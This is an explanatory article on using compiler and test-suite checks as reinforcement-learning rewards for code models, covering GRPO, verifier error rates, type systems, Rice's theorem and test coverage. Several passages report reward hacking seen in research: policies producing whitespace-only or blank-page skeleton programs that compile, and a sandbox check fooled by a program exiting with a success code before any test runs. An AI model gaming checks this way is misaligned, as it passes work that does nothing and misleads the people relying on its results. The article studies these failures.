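# Compile-and-run checks as a training signal for code models: what they catch, what they miss and what the model learns

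## Compile-and-run rewards and their two kinds of error

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of source code and prose. Many then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a programming task, an automatic check gives the attempt a numerical reward, and training shifts the model towards attempts with higher rewards. The check usually uses a compiler to translate the program into a form that the machine can execute, then a test run to compare the program's output on a set of inputs with the correct output. A program that compiles and passes every test receives the reward.

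Researchers call this check a verifier, and the inputs with their expected results a test suite. The model being trained is the policy, the model before this training is the base model, and one attempt at one task is a rollout. The general approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tülu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open language models. Earlier methods scored answers with a second model trained to imitate human preferences, and RLVR replaces that model with a verification function. *Tülu 3* applied RLVR to mathematics and exact instruction-following, and left more complex verifiers to later work. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write that RLVR is appealing because the reward takes little compute, needs no human annotation, and has been widely assumed to be hard to game. They are more skeptical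 themselves, because a verifier is also a program and has its own faults.

### One task through the loop

Suppose a model must write a program that takes a list of between 1 and 100,000 whole numbers and prints the largest sum of any unbroken, non-empty stretch of the list. For the list 4, −6, 5, 2, the answer is 7. The task's author attached a dozen test lists, the longest with 100 numbers, and computed the expected answers with a reference solution, a program the author believes is correct.

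The policy receives the task as its prompt and writes several independent answers, which differ because it draws each token (a word or word fragment) at random from a probability distribution. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, reports using 16 answers per question and 32 questions per training step, for a total of 512 answers, or rollouts, per step. An answer may contain pages of reasoning around the program, so a script extracts the code and discards the rest.

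The compiler runs next, if the language has one. A C++ program with a syntax error fails at this step, while in Python the same error appears when the interpreter loads the file. The tests must then run in isolation, because nobody has read the code. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal version in Python. The function writes the candidate program and the tests to a temporary folder, runs the testing tool pytest with a three-second limit, and returns 1.0 if pytest exits with the success code and 0.0 otherwise, including after a time-out. According to a comment in the listing, a production system needs a hardened sandbox, resource limits and network isolation. One reason for caution is that the function would return 1.0 for a "solution" that ended the whole process with a success code before pytest had run a single test.

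Real training runs limit execution time and memory. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on short Python problems and limited each execution to 10 seconds and 2 GB of memory. These limits let naive brute-force solutions finish but stopped infinite loops. Execution is slow compared with the rest of the check, so DeepSeek's system runs it while generating further answers.

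### From rewards to an update

The rewards now have to change the model. Most recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the other rollouts on the same task. The comparison yields a number called the advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the rollout's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The advantage is the number of standard deviations by which the rollout's reward is above or below the group's mean. The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) estimates the baseline with a separate value model, usually about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's mean as the baseline, so it doesn't need a value model.

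Take eight rollouts on the task above, written in C++. Two of them pass, so m is 0.25 and s is 0.43.

| What the rollout contains | Result of the check | Reward | Advantage | Correct program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scan of the list, keeping the best sum so far | Passes all tests | 1 | +1.73 | Yes |
| The same scan, but the best sum starts at 0 | Passes all tests | 1 | +1.73 | No |
| A correct program, then a usage example, which the script extracts by mistake | Does not compile | 0 | −0.58 | Yes |
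| A scan with a missing semicolon | Does not compile | 0 | −0.58 | No |
| A call to a function that does not exist | Does not compile | 0 | −0.58 | No |
| The sum of all positive numbers | Wrong output | 0 | −0.58 | No |
| A loop that never ends | Exceeds the time limit | 0 | −0.58 | No |
| A read far outside the list | Crashes | 0 | −0.58 | No |

Training then raises the probability of the rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. *Ockhamareto* (2026) points out that standard GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so the probabilities of a buggy line and the lines around it are raised or lowered together. Clipping keeps a single update small by removing the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio to its old value. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a token with probability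 0.01, for which the common setting of 0.2 puts the upper bound at 0.012. A penalty on the policy's distance from a reference model also limits the update, but DAPO leaves this penalty out.

The formula simplifies when there are only two possible rewards. If a share p of the group passes, each pass has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). A single pass among 16 rollouts therefore gets +3.87, while each pass in a group where 15 of 16 succeed gets +0.26. Tülu 3 (with PPO) used rewards of 10 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and DAPO uses 1 and −1, but under this formula any such pair gives the same advantages as 1 and 0.

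When all the rewards in a group are equal, every r equals m and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The gradient is then zero, and the task contributes nothing to the update, whether the policy solved it every time or never. DAPO discards such groups and keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with mixed ones. These groups become more common during training because more prompts reach a perfect score. In DAPO's mathematics experiments, adding this filter raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 42 to 50 points. Batjargal and Tomuro sample four programs per problem and, if the rewards are all equal, continue sampling up to eight.

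A model can therefore learn from a test suite only when the suite scores some rollouts differently from others. If all 16 attempts at a task pass but half of them are wrong, training does not correct the wrong ones.

Partial credit is another way to break ties. Batjargal and Tomuro reward the proportion of tests passed, less a penalty for errors and time-outs. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (2026) also starts from the fraction of tests passed, and subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Option-GRPO* (2026) gives 0.1 for code that parses but whose imports fail, 0.3 for a runtime error, 0.7 for output of the right type, and 1.0 only for code that passes its generated tests. All of these schemes deliberately give some reward to wrong programs, in the hope that a less wrong program is a step towards a right one.

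### From compiler feedback to GRPO

The earliest of these systems, CompCoder, used only the compiler's result. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, built it on a small code model and gave it +1 for code that compiled and −1 for code that did not. *CodeRL* (2022) added unit tests, which are small tests of a program's behaviour, and its analysis separated the example tests that come with a problem from the hidden ones that decide whether a solution counts as correct. PPOCoder, from Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used four reward levels: +1 for passing all the tests, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for a runtime error and −1 for a compile error. It also scored structural similarity to a known solution, because the compiler's signal alone was too sparse. Tests may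 leave parts of a long program unexecuted, so Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *StepCoder*, masked those parts out of the update. They also checked the tests in their training set by hand. *RLEF*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025, let the model revise its program over several turns with feedback from a small public set of tests, and judged the final version on a fuller private set.

DeepSeek then made the plain version of the reward the standard one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using compiler feedback on test cases for problems from LeetCode, a programming-exercise site, and calls rule-based validation "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. Its first variant, R1-Zero, was trained by applying GRPO directly to the base model, without first teaching it to imitate worked solutions. The rewards were rule-based and covered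 correct answers and correct format. According to the report, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because large-scale training had shown that they could be gamed. The coding data consisted of 17,000 competition problems with hidden tests and 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub with unit tests. Within months, DAPO and other recipes modified GRPO's details, and by late 2026, according to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models relied on RLVR.

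### False positives and false negatives

Two rows of the table show verifier errors. The program whose best sum starts at 0 prints 0 for the list −3, −1, −2, where the right answer is −1. It passes because no test list consists only of negative numbers. This is a false positive, meaning that the verifier accepts a wrong program. The other error is a false negative, meaning that the verifier rejects a correct program, in this case because the extraction script spoiled it. The update reinforces the wrong program exactly as much as the right one, and it discourages the spoiled program as much as the one with the missing semicolon.

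Both definitions need a standard of correctness outside the verifier, and Gupta and Joshi take it to be the reward that the designer intends. They add that deciding what the designer intends is itself a choice. For example, a program that tries every possible stretch gives the right sum for any list, but slowly. Rewarding it is correct if the task's author wanted only the right sum, but a false positive if the author also wanted an answer within two seconds for 100,000 numbers. People who disagree about whether a verifier erred may therefore disagree about what the task asked for.

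*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the share of wrong programs that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate as the share of correct programs that it rejects. In the group of eight, the verifier accepted one of six wrong programs (17%) and rejected one of two correct ones (50%). Youden's index, a common single measure of a verifier, is the share of correct programs accepted minus the share of wrong programs accepted, or 0.33 here. The share of rewarded programs that are wrong is a separate measure, and in this group it is one half.

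The error rates also depend on the policy that writes the programs. Most of the wrong programs in the table fail in ways that any test would catch. A better policy no longer leaves out semicolons, and its remaining mistakes are more like the one with the negative lists. The same suite, with the same gap, would then have a higher false-positive rate. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs, whereas in training the verifier checks outputs that change as the policy changes.

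Gaps of this kind are common in suites that people train on. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks for code reinforcement learning in which 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. These errors are specific to particular tasks and persist, so a wrong program that passes once will pass on every later attempt.

False negatives have more varied causes. The reference solution may be wrong; Gupta and Joshi report wrong references for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a widely used set of Python exercises. Tests added to catch false positives can also reject correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a problem for which the generated tests exposed wrong programs, but with inputs so heavy that most correct solutions timed out. For two other problems, the new tests gave correct programs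 inputs that the specification had ruled out. On one problem, however, the added tests removed a large share of the false positives and rejected almost no correct solutions. On another, the false-positive rate fell from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of correct solutions that passed fell from 100% to 80.52%, a loss that the paper describes as acceptable.

### What the author wants and what the tests measure

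*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard reward as 1 if the program's output on input I equals O for every pair (I, O) in the test suite, and 0 otherwise. The paper describes this suite as "assumed ideal", and whether the reward reliably identifies correct programs depends on that assumption. *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Wang, Zhangzeng and colleagues, 2024) makes the same assumption without comment when it states that programs that pass unit tests "can be deemed functionally correct". An ideal suite for the stretch-sum task would separate right programs from wrong ones over every list of up to 100,000 numbers, but the actual suite has twelve lists.

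People who write contest tasks choose their tests with care, but the tests in a training set often come from elsewhere. DeepSeek gathered 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two contest sites whose original test cases are not public. It had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs, used correct submissions to discard invalid tests, and then selected tests that caught flaws in incorrect submissions. This is sensible, but which mistakes the tests catch depends on the incorrect submissions available, and a policy in training may make mistakes that none of those contestants made.

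An author may also want properties other than correct output. The time limit makes the reward depend on speed, but only when inputs are large enough for a slow program to exceed it. A program that tries every stretch of consecutive numbers in a list examines about 5,000 stretches for a list of 100 numbers and about 5 billion for a list of 100,000, so the limit penalizes it only if the test suite includes a long enough list. DeepSeek-R1's hidden tests cover performance as well as correctness, but *RLPF* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning for code generally still rewards correctness, with efficiency measured only after training.

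Memory safety means that a program reads and writes only the memory that belongs to it. A C++ solution that reserves room for 1,000 numbers stays within its memory on all twelve test lists but goes outside it on a list of 2,000. Security concerns inputs from someone who wants the program to misbehave. An attacker can do little with a function that sums a list, but more with one that returns whichever file a user names. The tests for that function request files that exist and perhaps one that does not. Unless a test also requests a file outside the permitted folder, a function that returns such a file earns the same reward of 1 as one that refuses.

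## What the compiler can establish before the program runs

A compiler checks the whole program, including lines that no test reaches, while a test suite covers only the inputs it contains. But the compiler checks only the program's text, and the mistakes it can rule out depend on the language.

### The checks in order

A compiler first parses the program, checking that the text follows the language's grammar. This catches unbalanced brackets and missing semicolons. Name resolution then matches every name with a declaration, which catches misspelled variables and calls to functions that do not exist. Type checking assigns each expression a type, such as number or text, and confirms that every operation receives types it accepts.

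*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these checks with a half-written function in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. The function stores a number in `num`, and the code so far ends with `parseInt(num`, a call that expects text. Adding a semicolon here would break the grammar. Extending the name to `number` would refer to an undeclared variable. Continuing with `, 10)` is grammatical and uses only declared names, but it passes a number where text belongs. CodeLlama 34B generated this continuation. Across the open models in the paper's experiments, syntax errors made up 6% of compile errors on average, and type errors, which in the paper include undeclared names, made up the other 94%.

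Rust also checks ownership and lifetimes. Every value has one owner, and the program frees the value when the owner goes out of scope. Other code may borrow the value through a reference, but the reference must not outlive the value, and nothing else may use the value while one borrower can change it. *Generative Compilation* (2026) describes a mistake Claude Opus 4.8 made while updating a library that validates security certificates. The model created a temporary object and stored a reference to its contents, but the object would be destroyed at the end of the statement. The compiler rejected this with error E0716, and the model fixed it by storing the object in a variable, which kept it alive longer. In C, the equivalent mistake usually compiles and leaves a pointer to memory that the program no longer owns.

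"It compiles" therefore means different things in different languages:

| Mistake | Python | C | Java | Safe Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing bracket | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Misspelled variable | Fails when the line runs | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Text passed where a number belongs | Fails when the line runs, if at all | Error or warning | Rejected | Rejected |
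| Local variable read before it has a value | Fails when the line runs | At most a warning | Rejected | Rejected |
| Memory used after its release | Cannot occur in ordinary code | At most a warning | Cannot occur in ordinary code | Rejected |
| Index past the end of a list | Fails when the line runs | May go unnoticed | Fails when the line runs | Fails when the line runs |
| Wrong formula | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

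C compilers check types but offer little protection against misused pointers. Schwartzbach's *Lecture Notes on Static Analysis* gives a C program of about a dozen lines that reads through a null pointer, writes to freed memory, frees the same memory twice and leaks other memory. Neither the GCC compiler with its usual warnings nor the checking tool lint reported an error, though compilers have since gained warnings for some of these mistakes.

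CompCoder, the early system that earned +1 for code that compiled, tested compilation with a Python module that checks little more than syntax. Code with a misspelled variable could therefore still earn the reward, whereas a Java compiler would have rejected it.

### A function that passes every check

The following Rust function should return the nth hexagonal number, n(2n − 1):

```rust
fn hexagonal(n: i32) -> i32 {
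    let mut total = 0;
    for i in 1..=n {
        total += 2 * i - 1;
    }
    total
}
```

The grammar is correct, every name is declared, every value is a 32-bit integer, and the function borrows nothing. But the loop adds up the first n odd numbers, whose sum is n², so for n = 3 the function returns 9 instead of 15. Changing the term to `4 * i - 3` would correct it. Both versions have the same types and are equally valid under the language's rules.

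The function is a lightly reworded version of one from *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026), which found it among the published outputs of VERT, a C-to-Rust translator. The wrong formula matches the right one at n = 0 and n = 1, so a test on only those two values would also accept it.

### Rice's theorem

A better compiler could not close this gap for all programs. Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can take any program and always finish with a correct answer about whether it has that property.

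Suppose a perfect checker for the hexagonal-number function existed. Take any program P and write a new function that runs P, ignores its result, and then returns n(2n − 1). The new function computes hexagonal numbers if P finishes and never returns if P runs forever. Checking the new function would therefore show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

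The theorem concerns what a program does, whereas a type checker enforces rules about how it is written. Designers make those rules strict enough to prevent certain errors in any program that follows them, so the checker also rejects some harmless programs. Schwartzbach gives the example of a function that receives a null pointer in one call and a number in another, but does arithmetic only on the number. The function never fails, but the type checker rejects it. CodeLlama's call to `parseInt` is similar, because JavaScript would convert the number to text and keep running.

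Such rejections appear to be uncommon. *MultiPL-E* (2022), a benchmark covering many programming languages, ran TypeScript programs from the model Codex without checking their types first. The share of correct programs did not change significantly, so the type checker had mostly rejected programs that were wrong anyway.

Rice's theorem also allows correct verdicts on particular programs. A person can prove that the function above is wrong, and a machine can check the proof. A checker can also answer "don't know" without contradicting the theorem. The theorem does not apply when both the inputs and the running time are limited. The function above takes one 32-bit integer, which has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer could try them all. The stretch-sum task also has a finite number of possible lists, but trying them all would take far too long.

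### What safe Rust guarantees

Safe Rust is the part of the language in which the compiler enforces all of its memory rules. It excludes undefined behaviour, meaning operations for which the language defines no result. Rust's guide to unsafe code lists the main cases, including following a pointer to memory that is no longer valid, and data races, in which threads access the same memory without coordination and at least one writes to it. Some of the protection comes from checks made while the program runs, so a program that reads past the end of a list compiles but stops with an error when it reaches the bad index.

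The guarantee is narrower than the word "safe" suggests. According to the same guide, a program can deadlock, leak memory, overflow an integer, abort or delete the production database and still count as safe. Such a program is probably incorrect, the guide says, but it is impractical to rule out these behaviours.

The keyword `unsafe` permits five operations that Rust otherwise forbids: following raw pointers, calling unsafe functions, implementing unsafe traits (interfaces with conditions that the compiler cannot check), using global variables that can change, and reading the fields of unions, which store different types in the same memory. The compiler still applies all its other checks, but the programmer must make sure that these five operations are valid. The Rust Book's *Unsafe Rust* chapter explains that tasks such as writing an operating system would be impossible without them. Rust's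 reference manual warns that no formal model defines what unsafe code may do, so its list of forbidden behaviour may be incomplete. Rewarding a model for code that compiles therefore does not assure memory safety unless the verifier also restricts `unsafe`.

Translation from C to Rust is a good test of the guarantee's value, because the original program shows what the new one should do. Hassnain surveyed 34 translation systems that use language models and re-tested all eleven that had released runnable code in both languages. Scripts ran each pair on the same inputs and compared every output. A difference counted only where the C program had no undefined behaviour.

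All eleven systems had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects, of which 93 were wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. Defect rates varied widely. VERT had defects in 48 of 305 functions, compared with 6 of 286 for FLOURINE. In one FLOURINE translation, the Rust code shifts an 8-bit number by 8, 16 or 24 places before combining it with others. The shift has no effect, so the function returns 337 where the C returns 775,475,992. A translation of the Unix tool `tail` prints the last three lines when the user asks for the last three bytes. Another function never uses the argument that sets how much text to append. The argument's name begins with an underscore, so the Rust compiler does not warn that it is unused.

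Besides compiling these programs, the systems checked them with tests, fuzzers (tools that generate many inputs automatically) or model checkers, and those additional checks accepted 86 of the faulty translations. For 81 of the 86, the released check had never compared the C and Rust programs on an input that exposes the defect. The true number of defects is probably higher, because Hassnain's scripts caught only 20% to 91% of deliberately planted bugs, depending on the system. In 12 cases, however, the Rust differed from the C because it followed a bug fix or a recorded expected output.

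### Rewarding compilation alone

Compiling is still attractive as a reward, since it needs no tests and no sandbox for untrusted code, but short programs are more likely to compile. If each line had a 2% chance of containing a compile error, a program of 5 lines would compile 90% of the time and one of 50 lines only 36% of the time. Rewarding compilation would therefore favour short programs, whether or not they did the task.

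The extreme case is a program made only of spaces, which compiles. Wang and colleagues noticed while building CompCoder that reinforcement learning leads the model to produce such programs. They set a minimum length, counted blank output as a failure and penalized the policy for moving far from its starting point. With these safeguards, 94% of 25-token completions compiled, compared with 47% for the comparison model. Similarity to the original code stayed about the same, but neither result shows whether the code worked.

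More recent models learn subtler ways to satisfy the compiler without doing the task. In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write web pages in React, a JavaScript framework. When the reward came only from a compiler and a linter (a tool that flags suspicious or untidy code), about 74% of the programs compiled, but the model had learned to write a minimal skeleton that displayed a blank page. Adding a language model that read the code and judged whether it did the task restored the gains in quality. They ran most configurations only once, so the exact percentage matters less than the behaviour.

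Three years earlier, *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (Jain, Adiole and colleagues, 2023) introduced RLCF (Reinforcement Learning with Coordinated Feedback), which combines a compiler with a second grader and was designed for Java code without tests. If a program fails to compile, the system cuts it off at the first error and gives a reward of −1 there, which places the penalty near the mistake. If it compiles, a second language model compares it with a human-written solution, with neither labeled. The policy gets a higher reward when its program looks more like the human-written one.

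Each grader alone was easy to satisfy. For a task that asked for "bust" or "win" depending on the sum of three numbers, training with the compiler alone produced code that passed all the static checks but made no sense. Training with the second model alone produced code that resembled the solution but contained trivial errors. The results for CodeGen, a model with 350 million parameters, show the cost of using only the compiler:

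| Training of CodeGen | Programs that compile | Programs that pass the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model and fine-tuning | 60.7% | 4.5% |
| Reward for compiling only | 72.4% | 3.6% |
| RLCF | 71.8% | 5.1% |

On CodeT5, a larger model, the compile-only reward left the share of passing programs almost unchanged at 4.2%, while RLCF raised it to 6.3%. These models are small by current standards, and RLCF's second grader can also reward a wrong program if it resembles a solution.

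Compile errors matter most for models that make many of them. Mündler and colleagues prevented type errors by blocking invalid tokens as the model wrote. This more than halved compile errors but raised the number of correct programs by only 3.5 to 5.5%. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) used learned filters to block TypeScript code that would not compile. With these filters, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29 of 50 tasks within ten attempts per task, up from 13, but no other model gained more than two tasks.

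A compile check can also be one part of a larger reward. *RLPF* scores failed programs from −0.05 when no code can be extracted to +0.10 when the code runs but gives the wrong output, with 0 for code that does not compile. The bonuses are small so that working code still scores much higher. But if no program in a group works, the GRPO formula scales up these small differences, so they affect training as much as large ones would. For agents that edit whole projects, *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) proposes rewarding each step based on changes in the compiler's error messages and on measures of whether the edit is safe and in the right place.

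### Static checks compared with execution

*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares five rewards on Python tasks, using four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The format reward checks only that the answer contains code, and the syntax reward checks that the code parses. The similarity reward compares the code with a reference solution. The static-checking reward is the score from Pylint, a tool that looks for undefined names, unreachable code and poor style. The execution reward is the share of tests passed. All runs used GRPO on 1,438 hard problems.

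The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder solved on its first attempt after each kind of training. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add tests to two existing Python benchmarks, and LiveCodeBench consists of contest problems.

| Reward | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 88.4 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 70.9 | 29.7 |
| Format | 88.4 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 70.4 | 29.8 |
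| Syntax | 89.6 | 81.7 | 84.4 | 71.7 | 29.5 |
| Similarity | 86.6 | 79.9 | 83.9 | 70.9 | 28.0 |
| Static checking | 85.4 | 78.7 | 86.2 | 69.8 | 30.0 |
| Execution | 91.5 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 72.0 | 29.1 |

Ouyang and colleagues call static checking a strong alternative to execution because it improved three of the four models. The evidence for this model is weaker. Static checking gave the best score on MBPP, but on MBPP+, which has stricter tests, the model did slightly worse than before training. On HumanEval+ it solved nine fewer of the 164 problems. Many of the other differences are only a few problems, and each result comes from a single run.

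The case for static checking is clearer on training time. For Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, which write code from left to right, training with execution took 2.06 and 1.93 times as long as training with the format and syntax rewards, while training with static checking took only a little longer. The other two models are diffusion models, which start from a masked text and fill it in over many passes. They already take so long to generate text that running the tests added little to their training time.

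Training DiffuCoder, one of the diffusion models, with a syntax reward alone cut its HumanEval score from 65.2% to 49.4%, while static checking raised it to 67.7%. Adding all the rewards together often made the diffusion models worse. Introducing them in stages, first format, then syntax, static checking and execution, recovered most of that loss for DiffuCoder and gave Qwen2.5-Coder smaller gains.

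## How wrong algorithms and boundary failures pass the tests

A wrong formula can still compile, so the verifier relies on its tests to catch it. A test exposes a fault only if its input triggers the fault, and many faults occur on only a small share of possible inputs.

### The chance of missing a fault

Suppose a generator draws test inputs at random, and a program gives the wrong output on a share q of the inputs drawn. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − q. If the draws are independent, all n tests miss it with probability

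(1 − q)^n

The faulty scan from the stretch-sum task shows how large this can be. In Python it looks like this:

```python
def best_stretch(numbers):
    best = 0
    current = 0
    for x in numbers:
        current = max(current + x, x)
        best = max(best, current)
    return best
```

`current` is the largest sum of any stretch that ends at the present number, and `best` is the largest such sum so far. Because `best` starts at 0, the function fails exactly when every number in the list is negative. Starting `best` at `numbers[0]` would fix this.

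If each test is a random list of ten numbers, each as likely to be negative as positive, all ten are negative with probability (1/2)^10, so a test exposes the fault with probability q = 1/1024. A suite of 100 such lists misses the fault with probability (1023/1024)^100, or about 91%. Reducing that probability to below 5% takes about 3,070 lists (roughly 3/q), or about 3.1 million if each list has 20 numbers. But a single chosen test, the list containing only −1, always exposes the fault.

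Improving the test generator also helps more than running more tests with the same one. If the generator first picks a list length between 1 and 10 at random, short lists come up often and q rises to about 1/10. Only about one in 37,000 suites of 100 tests would then miss the fault.

### A wrong algorithm that everyday inputs do not expose

The scan is a correct method with one bad starting value. Other programs use a method that is wrong in general but works on familiar cases. Suppose the task is to pay an amount with as few coins as possible. A greedy program repeatedly takes the largest coin that is no bigger than the amount left. This always gives the right answer for the American coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents. But with coins of 1, 3 and 4 and an amount of 6, it uses three coins (4 + 1 + 1) when two would be enough (3 + 3).

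A correct program first finds the fewest coins needed for every smaller amount. To pay 6, the last coin must be a 1, a 3 or a 4, which leaves 5, 3 or 2 to pay. Paying 5 or 2 takes two coins and paying 3 takes only one, so the program pays 6 with two 3s.

With coins of 1, 3 and 4, the greedy program fails on 24 of the amounts from 1 to 100 (6, 10, 14 and so on up to 98). Ten tests with random amounts from this range would therefore miss the error only about 6% of the time. If every test uses American coins, however, the greedy program always gives the right answer, so no number of tests would expose the error.

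### Why more random tests stop helping

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) measured how the share of wrong submissions detected changes with the number of tests. Ma, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,840 recent contest problems with an average of about 37 wrong human submissions each. A language model supplied random inputs, and a correct solution supplied the expected outputs. As the number of tests grew, the share detected rose quickly at first, then levelled off below 100%.

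Their explanation is that tests from the same generator tend to expose the same errors. If the average correlation between tests is ρ, n tests are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.05, a hundred tests are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and adding more tests can never raise that number above 20.

Even with independent tests, the curve would look similar if some wrong programs were harder to detect than others. If half of them have q = 0.1 and the other half have q = 0, then 50 tests detect almost 50% of them and 5,000 tests detect hardly any more. The greedy coin program has q = 0 when the generator uses only American coins.

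Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) report figures consistent with this in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*. They took 41 Codeforces problems from spring 2026 and found 63 wrong programs, all written by language models, that passed the sample tests in the problem statements. A single random input caught 17.5% of them on average. Ten random inputs caught 32% and 50 caught 45%, whereas ten would have caught 85% if q were 0.175 for every program. Fifty inputs chosen by a coding agent (a language model that can write and run programs) caught 95%. The 63 programs include only those that at least one of the compared methods exposed, so every method's true detection rate is probably lower.

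### The kinds of fault that escape

Most functional faults that survive testing fall into a few groups:

| Kind of fault | Example | Input that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty or extreme input | An average that divides by the length of the list | An empty list |
| Integer overflow | A sum stored in 32 bits | Three numbers of one billion each |
| Ties | A program that should name the first of several equal winners but names the last | Two equal top scores |
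| Rare branch | A leap-year rule that checks only for divisibility by 4 | The year 1900 |
| Heuristic that suits typical data | Greedy coin change | Coins 1, 3 and 4, amount 6 |
| Few possible outputs | A program that always prints NO | Any case where the answer is YES |

Overflow depends on the size of the values. A signed 32-bit integer can hold at most 2,147,483,647, so a sum of three billion does not fit, and on most machines it comes out as −1,294,967,296. Tests with small values cannot reveal this, no matter how many are run.

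When a task has only two possible answers, a program can also pass by luck. One that guesses YES or NO at random passes four single-question tests with probability 1/16. Across 16 such attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Contest authors often prevent this by putting many questions into one test. For example, a Codeforces problem about typing with the backspace key allows up to 100,000 questions in a single input, and the program must answer all of them correctly.

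Some faults are so rare that exposing them takes a deliberately constructed input. Programs often compare long strings by comparing their hashes, which are short numbers computed from the strings, but two different strings occasionally collide, meaning they have the same hash. With a billion possible hashes, the chance that two random strings collide is about one in a billion. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reads a program and looks for an input that breaks it. For some hash functions, the agent computes a collision directly. For others, it generates many random strings and looks for any two with the same hash. The number of strings needed is on the order of the square root of the number of possible hashes, or tens of thousands in this example.

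Xie and colleagues also examined which faults the official tests miss on AtCoder, a major contest site. They took up to 200 accepted C++ submissions for each of 106 problems, 20,375 in all. Five coding agents wrote up to 50 inputs per problem, given the problem statement and one correct solution but not the official tests or the submissions. They counted a submission as wrong if, on any input within the stated limits, it crashed or disagreed with the majority of eight accepted solutions.

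The inputs from OpenAI's Codex agent exposed 589 wrong submissions (2.9%), and those from all five agents together exposed 906 (4.4%). Both figures are minimums, because other faults may remain. Xie and colleagues also checked the eight reference solutions against larger samples of accepted programs, and withdrew 123 findings after the references for one problem disagreed with most of the sample.

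A language model sorted the 589 submissions by cause. The largest groups were missing special cases (97), wrong greedy choices (73), off-by-one errors (64) and integer overflow (62). Another 33 submissions handled ties wrongly. These counts are rough, because a second model assigned the same cause to only 43% of a sample of 60. One accepted program looks for repeated text in a string and handles the first row of its table in a separate loop. That loop leaves out an update, so the program prints 0 instead of 1 for the string `aa`.

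### Why line coverage does not settle the matter

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. Low coverage is a warning because tests cannot expose a fault in a line they never run. High coverage is weaker evidence that the tests are adequate, since a test can run a faulty line and still pass. For example, calling `best_stretch` on the list 4, −6, 5, 2 executes every line of the function and returns the correct answer, 7.

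A faulty line can run on every test and still produce the right output. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia et al., 2023) gives an example from HumanEval, where the task is to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution sorted them correctly and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. The outputs for the original test inputs happened to be in order anyway, so the solution passed. Comparing the list 6, 8, 1 with itself exposed the error.

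Coverage also cannot reveal code that the author forgot to write. A leap-year function that omits the century rule has no line for it, so a suite can reach 100% coverage without testing 1900. Missing special cases were the largest group in the AtCoder audit.

Liu and colleagues measured how many wrong solutions HumanEval's original tests miss. Their method, EvalPlus, uses ChatGPT to generate about 30 difficult inputs per task, then alters them automatically to make about 1,000 more. Adding these to the original tests raised the average from 9.6 tests per task to 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, which means that about 20 of the 145 solutions that had passed the original tests failed the larger suite.

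They then looked for much smaller suites that kept some property of the large one:

| Test suite | Tests per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Original tests plus enough to run every branch that the full suite runs | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Original tests plus enough to reject the wrong programs of other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Full suite | 764 | 76.2% |

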